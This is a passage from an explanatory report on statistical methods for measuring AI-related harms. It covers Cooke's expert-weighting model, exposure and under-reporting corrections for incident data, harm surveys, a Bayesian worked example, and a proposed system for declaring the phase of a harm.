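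Vignettes are better suited to the dispute over whether democracy experts have become more pessimistic. If the same experts score the same invented cases every few years and their scores become harsher, their standards have tightened. V-Dem's model doesn't correct for this automatically, because it uses one set of thresholds per expert for all years. The AI Safety Index could check for this by including the same two or three invented companies in every edition.

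### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

Vignettes have no correct answers, so they can't show which experts know most. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that can. Experts answer both the questions of interest and calibration questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, experts give a median and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

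A study of food poisoning for the US Centers for Disease Control included a calibration question on how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

The method gives each expert a calibration score, which measures how often the truth falls where the expert said it would. For 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see the truth fall below the range about once, between the bottom of the range and the median nine times, between the median and the top nine times, and above the range once. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic behind it:

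T = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four intervals

N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have fallen there. If the 20 answers split 2, 8, 8 and 2 across the four intervals, T is 1.8 and the score is 0.62. An overconfident expert whose answers split 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a T of 20.4 and a score of about 0.0001.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts below a cut-off get no weight. Halving the width of every range roughly doubles the information score, but overconfidence cut the calibration score of the expert above by a factor of more than 4,000. Narrow ranges therefore do little to raise an expert's weight unless they contain the truth about as often as they should.

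The organisers then take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, rather than averaging the ends of their ranges. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the distributions keeps both ranges, while averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which neither expert considers plausible.

### Does Cooke's method work?

Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies, but this evidence was weaker than it looked. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers had judged the results by the method's own formula, on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

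*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) partly fixed this problem by setting the weights with 80% of each study's questions and testing them on the rest. However, it still scored them by the method's own formula. It covered 49 newer studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies, but the advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. Their average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

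Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates, which the formula doesn't reward. The errors from averaging the experts' medians were typically 1.65 times as large as those from Cooke's weights. They call this a 65% improvement, though it means that the errors shrank by 39%. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights shrank the errors by 32%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on Cooke's weights. In the salmonella example, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the combined distributions had medians close to the true figure of 200, with or without Cooke's weights. An AI survey could gain much of this benefit without calibration questions by asking for ranges and combining the resulting distributions.

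Some experts are better than others, however. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and found that luck couldn't produce differences as large as those in the real panels. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, so fame isn't a good way to find the best experts.

The method needs many calibration questions to tell experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements, whereas many studies use only about ten questions. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 related questions in three social-science studies provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In his simulations, where one surprise could affect many answers, the usual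 score wrongly rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%.

This would be a serious problem for AI. In the extinction tournament, for example, one surprise about language models would have made a forecaster get four questions wrong. A better set of calibration questions would cover a mix of topics, such as the number of fraud complaints that mention AI next year, the number of collisions per million miles in California, and the share of hospitals using a certain kind of software.

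Weighting experts by their accuracy on such questions could improve estimates of everyday harms. It would help much less in judging who is right about catastrophe, since forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions didn't predict their views on long-term risks.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied the method to combining language models' answers. It found that the method helped most when the panel included unreliable models, while simple averages were competitive when all the models were good. The same is probably true of people, so weighting the members of an already strong panel may not be worth the effort.

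### Adding the missing exposure

The most useful correction to incident data is often an estimate of exposure, such as miles driven. The US road safety regulator received 537 reports of crashes involving automated driving that caused injury or property damage in 2024, and 1,021 in 2025. It doesn't collect the miles driven, so Mengesha and colleagues used an industry association's reports and Waymo's announcements to estimate them at 57 million for 2024 and 187 million for 2025. On those estimates, reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, even though the number of reported crashes nearly doubled.

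The estimate for 2025 depends on Waymo's share of all automated miles. That share is 49% according to one source and 68% according to another, and the researchers averaged the results. The lower share alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the higher share about 7.5. Both are below the rate for 2024, so the estimated rate fell whichever share is used.

Other harms have no comparable exposure figures. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. They found a handful of documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years. They found no total for state and local police, who do most of the searching. They concluded that they couldn't tell from the data whether wrongful arrests were becoming more or less common relative to searches.

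One method ranks the evidence by type. Analysts use direct measurements if they exist, and otherwise use estimates pieced together from partial sources. They ask experts for a plausible range only if both are missing. If the experts can't agree, or their range covers more than a factor of 100, the analysts give no answer. Ranking the evidence this way prevents analysts from choosing a weak expert guess over good data, but it also makes them ignore useful expert judgement when the data are mediocre and the experts are good.

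### Estimating how much goes unreported

Analysts can estimate the reporting probability by sampling events from a source that records nearly everything, such as a company's internal log, and checking how many appear in the public database. If 10 of 200 sampled events appear, the estimated reporting probability is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 9%. Each public entry then represents between 11 and 42 actual events. Analysts need to repeat the check because the reporting probability can change.

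When there is no complete log of incidents, two incomplete lists can sometimes be used to estimate the total. Suppose one list contains 60 incidents, another contains 40, and 12 appear in both. The second list then contains 20% of the first list's incidents. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is 40 / 0.2, or 200. Epidemiologists call this method capture–recapture. It assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely mainly on news reports, so they would tend to contain the same incidents, and the method would underestimate the total. Combining a news database with insurance claims or hospital records would work better.

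Surveys of victims can also provide the reporting probability. Mengesha and colleagues cite research showing that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Mengesha and colleagues therefore multiply official complaints by about 20 to estimate the number of victims. In 2025, the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency investment scam that it associates with AI-generated media, which would mean about 1.24 million victims.

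However, only about 4,400 of that year's complaints about investment fraud mentioned AI. Multiplying those by 20 gives 88,000 victims. The true figure could be anywhere between the two estimates, since many victims wouldn't know that a scammer had used AI, and some of the 62,000 scams probably didn't involve it. Correcting for unreported cases can't resolve this, because the uncertainty is about which cases to count. The 4.8% is also old, from surveys between 2005 and 2017.

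### Asking people what has happened to them

Experience surveys do not rely on the incident record. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for very common harms, such as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and for harms too private to reach the news.

Recent surveys have produced useful figures on exposure, meaning how many people could be harmed, but they don't measure how many have been harmed. Rock Health, a digital health firm, found in December 2025 that 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024. Another survey found in October 2025 that 35% of Americans aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. A survey of American teenagers in April and May 2025 found that 52% regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support.

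A survey of harm could ask about exposure first, as the Global Corruption Barometer does. It might ask whether a chatbot had given the respondent medical advice in the past year, then whether they had followed it and needed treatment as a result. Researchers could ask firms whether an AI agent had deleted data or made a payment without permission. They could also survey employees of AI companies anonymously, asking whether they had seen anyone skip a required safety test. Employees can observe practices that reviewers of public documents can't, although few people hold these jobs and some may fear being identified.

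Such surveys work poorly for rare harms, partly because mistaken answers distort the estimate more as the harm gets rarer. If the true rate is 0.5% and 1% of unharmed respondents say yes by mistake, the estimate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate. Follow-up questions about what happened and when can remove some of those mistaken answers.

### A worked example

Suppose experts expect a chatbot to cause 2 incidents per million uses. A public record shows 3 incidents in 10 million uses, or 0.3 per million. To combine these figures, an analyst must decide how confident the experts are and how complete the record is.

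A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about a rate, because it excludes negative values and is easy to update with counts. It has two parameters, shape and rate. A shape of 10 and a rate of 5 give the experts' average of 2 incidents per million uses, and give their opinion the same weight as data showing 10 incidents in 5 million uses. The distribution then implies a 95% probability that the true rate is between about 1.0 and 3.4 per million. An analyst can show experts that range and adjust the parameters if it seems too narrow or too wide.

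If incidents occur independently and the record captures a share r of them, the updated estimate is:

incidents per million uses = (10 + 3) / (5 + 10r)

If every incident is reported, the estimate is 13/15, or 0.87 per million. If half are reported, it is 13/10, or 1.3 per million. The table shows how the combined estimate changes with the weight given to the experts, whose own estimate stays at 2 per million.

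| Weight of expert opinion | All incidents reported | Half reported | One in ten reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (record only) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 1 million uses | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| 5 million uses | 0.87 | 1.30 | 2.17 |
| 20 million uses | 1.43 | 1.72 | 2.05 |

Each estimate is a weighted average of the experts' figure and the incident rate corrected for under-reporting. If the experts' judgement is given as much weight as data from 5 million uses, and all incidents are reported, the experts get a third of the weight (5/15) and the record gets two-thirds. If only half of incidents are reported, the corrected rate doubles to 0.6 per million, but its weight falls to a half, because 10 million uses with half of incidents reported carry as much information as 5 million with full reporting. If 15% are reported, the corrected rate is 2 per million, the same as the experts' figure,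 so the weights don't affect the estimate.

The experts' influence shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the fixed 75% weight in the OWASP ranking. With 30 incidents in 100 million fully reported uses, the estimate would be 40/105, or 0.38 incidents per million uses, and the experts would have less than 5% of the weight. Data on catastrophes accumulate far too slowly for this to happen. If experts expect a 2% annual risk and their estimate is given as much weight as 50 years of data, ten years without a catastrophe lower the estimate only to about 1.7%.

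### What the combined estimate can hide

An analyst should check whether the experts' estimates are compatible with the incident data before combining them. If the experts' distribution were right and every incident were reported, the chance of seeing three or fewer incidents in 10 million uses would be about 1 in 600. The combined estimate of 0.87 would then be a compromise between two contradictory sources, and the analyst should find out which is wrong. The chance rises to about 5% if half of incidents are reported, and to 84% if one in ten is reported.

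When the reporting probability is unknown, mistaken expert opinion can also distort the analyst's view of how many incidents go unreported. Suppose the analyst initially considers full reporting and half reporting equally likely. The low count fits the experts' opinion much better if half of the incidents are missing, so the calculation now favours half reporting by 24 to 1, and the estimate is 1.28. If the experts were simply too pessimistic, the analyst would wrongly conclude that incidents were missing and end up closer to the experts' mistaken estimate. An audit or a victim survey provides evidence about reporting that doesn't depend on the experts.

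The analyst must also avoid counting evidence twice. Ideally, experts should answer before seeing the latest incident data. If ten experts rely on the same articles, their combined opinions should get less weight than data from 50 million uses, even if each opinion alone deserves as much weight as data from 5 million.

A panel's average may be a poor starting point if a few members give extreme answers. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that very large errors are common enough in experts' single-number forecasts that adding more forecasts may not stabilize the average. Using the experts' full probability distributions, weighted by their performance on calibration questions where possible, makes the starting point less sensitive to extreme answers.

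### Declaring a phase

Abraham and colleagues propose a less numerical way to combine the two kinds of evidence. A panel of experts would study incident trends, exposure and news coverage, then declare which of six phases a type of harm has reached, much as health agencies declare the phase of an epidemic. In the first phase there are no known incidents, in the second they are rare, and in the third they expand rapidly. The next two phases are "endemic", meaning that the harm continues at a steady level. It is "mitigated" if countermeasures are containing it and "unmitigated" if they are not. In the last phase, incidents are rare because countermeasures work.

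The researchers were responding partly to how quickly informal judgements can spread. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

Deepfakes are their main example without any official data to check against. They analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure by the number of GitHub users who had starred, or bookmarked, eight deepfake tools, giving older stars less weight, and adjusted for public attention using Google searches for "deepfake". The adjusted level of incidents rose in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged, and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months.

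The timing depends heavily on the exposure measure. Stars show interest in a free tool but not how often people use it, and they don't cover commercial deepfake services. If use grew tenfold while stars grew fivefold, harm per use would seem to have doubled even if it hadn't changed. Abraham and colleagues tried several rates at which old stars lose their value, and the result held each time. But those tests all used stars, so they can't show whether stars are a good measure.

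The choice of phase also depended on judgement. The researchers' six-phase rules classified the period since March 2022 as "endemic mitigated", because the level was only moderately high and had been falling slightly. They instead called it "endemic unmitigated", arguing that no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. The argument is reasonable, but the label matters because they recommend immediate investigation of unmitigated harms. Their evidence on countermeasures is also mixed, with a large drop in adjusted risk after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 but no such benefit from later international agreements and laws.

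Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the phase study, studied a narrower question and were more cautious. They concluded that the data couldn't settle whether American losses to deepfake investment scams were growing faster than people's exposure to them. Their best guess was that exposure was growing faster, which would suggest that people are getting better at avoiding the scams. This doesn't contradict the phase study, which covers all kinds of deepfake incidents rather than one kind of fraud. But a reader who saw only the "unmitigated" label would be more confident than the evidence justifies.

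No independent panel has tested the approach. For deepfakes, the researchers made the declaration themselves. For self-driving cars, where the automatic rules failed to match California's collision reports, they argued that a knowledgeable person could do better by reading the incidents. They identified the main changes in risk as Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's first appearance in the data in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. That is plausible, but they already had the collision data, so it wasn't a blind test.

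A test could give several panels the same incident reports for self-driving cars, without the collision data, and have each panel assign a phase to every six-month period before seeing the others' answers. The organisers could then measure reliability by comparing the panels' answers with each other, and validity by comparing them with the collision rate per mile. They could also include a few invented incident histories as vignettes, to check whether all the panels use "endemic" the same way.
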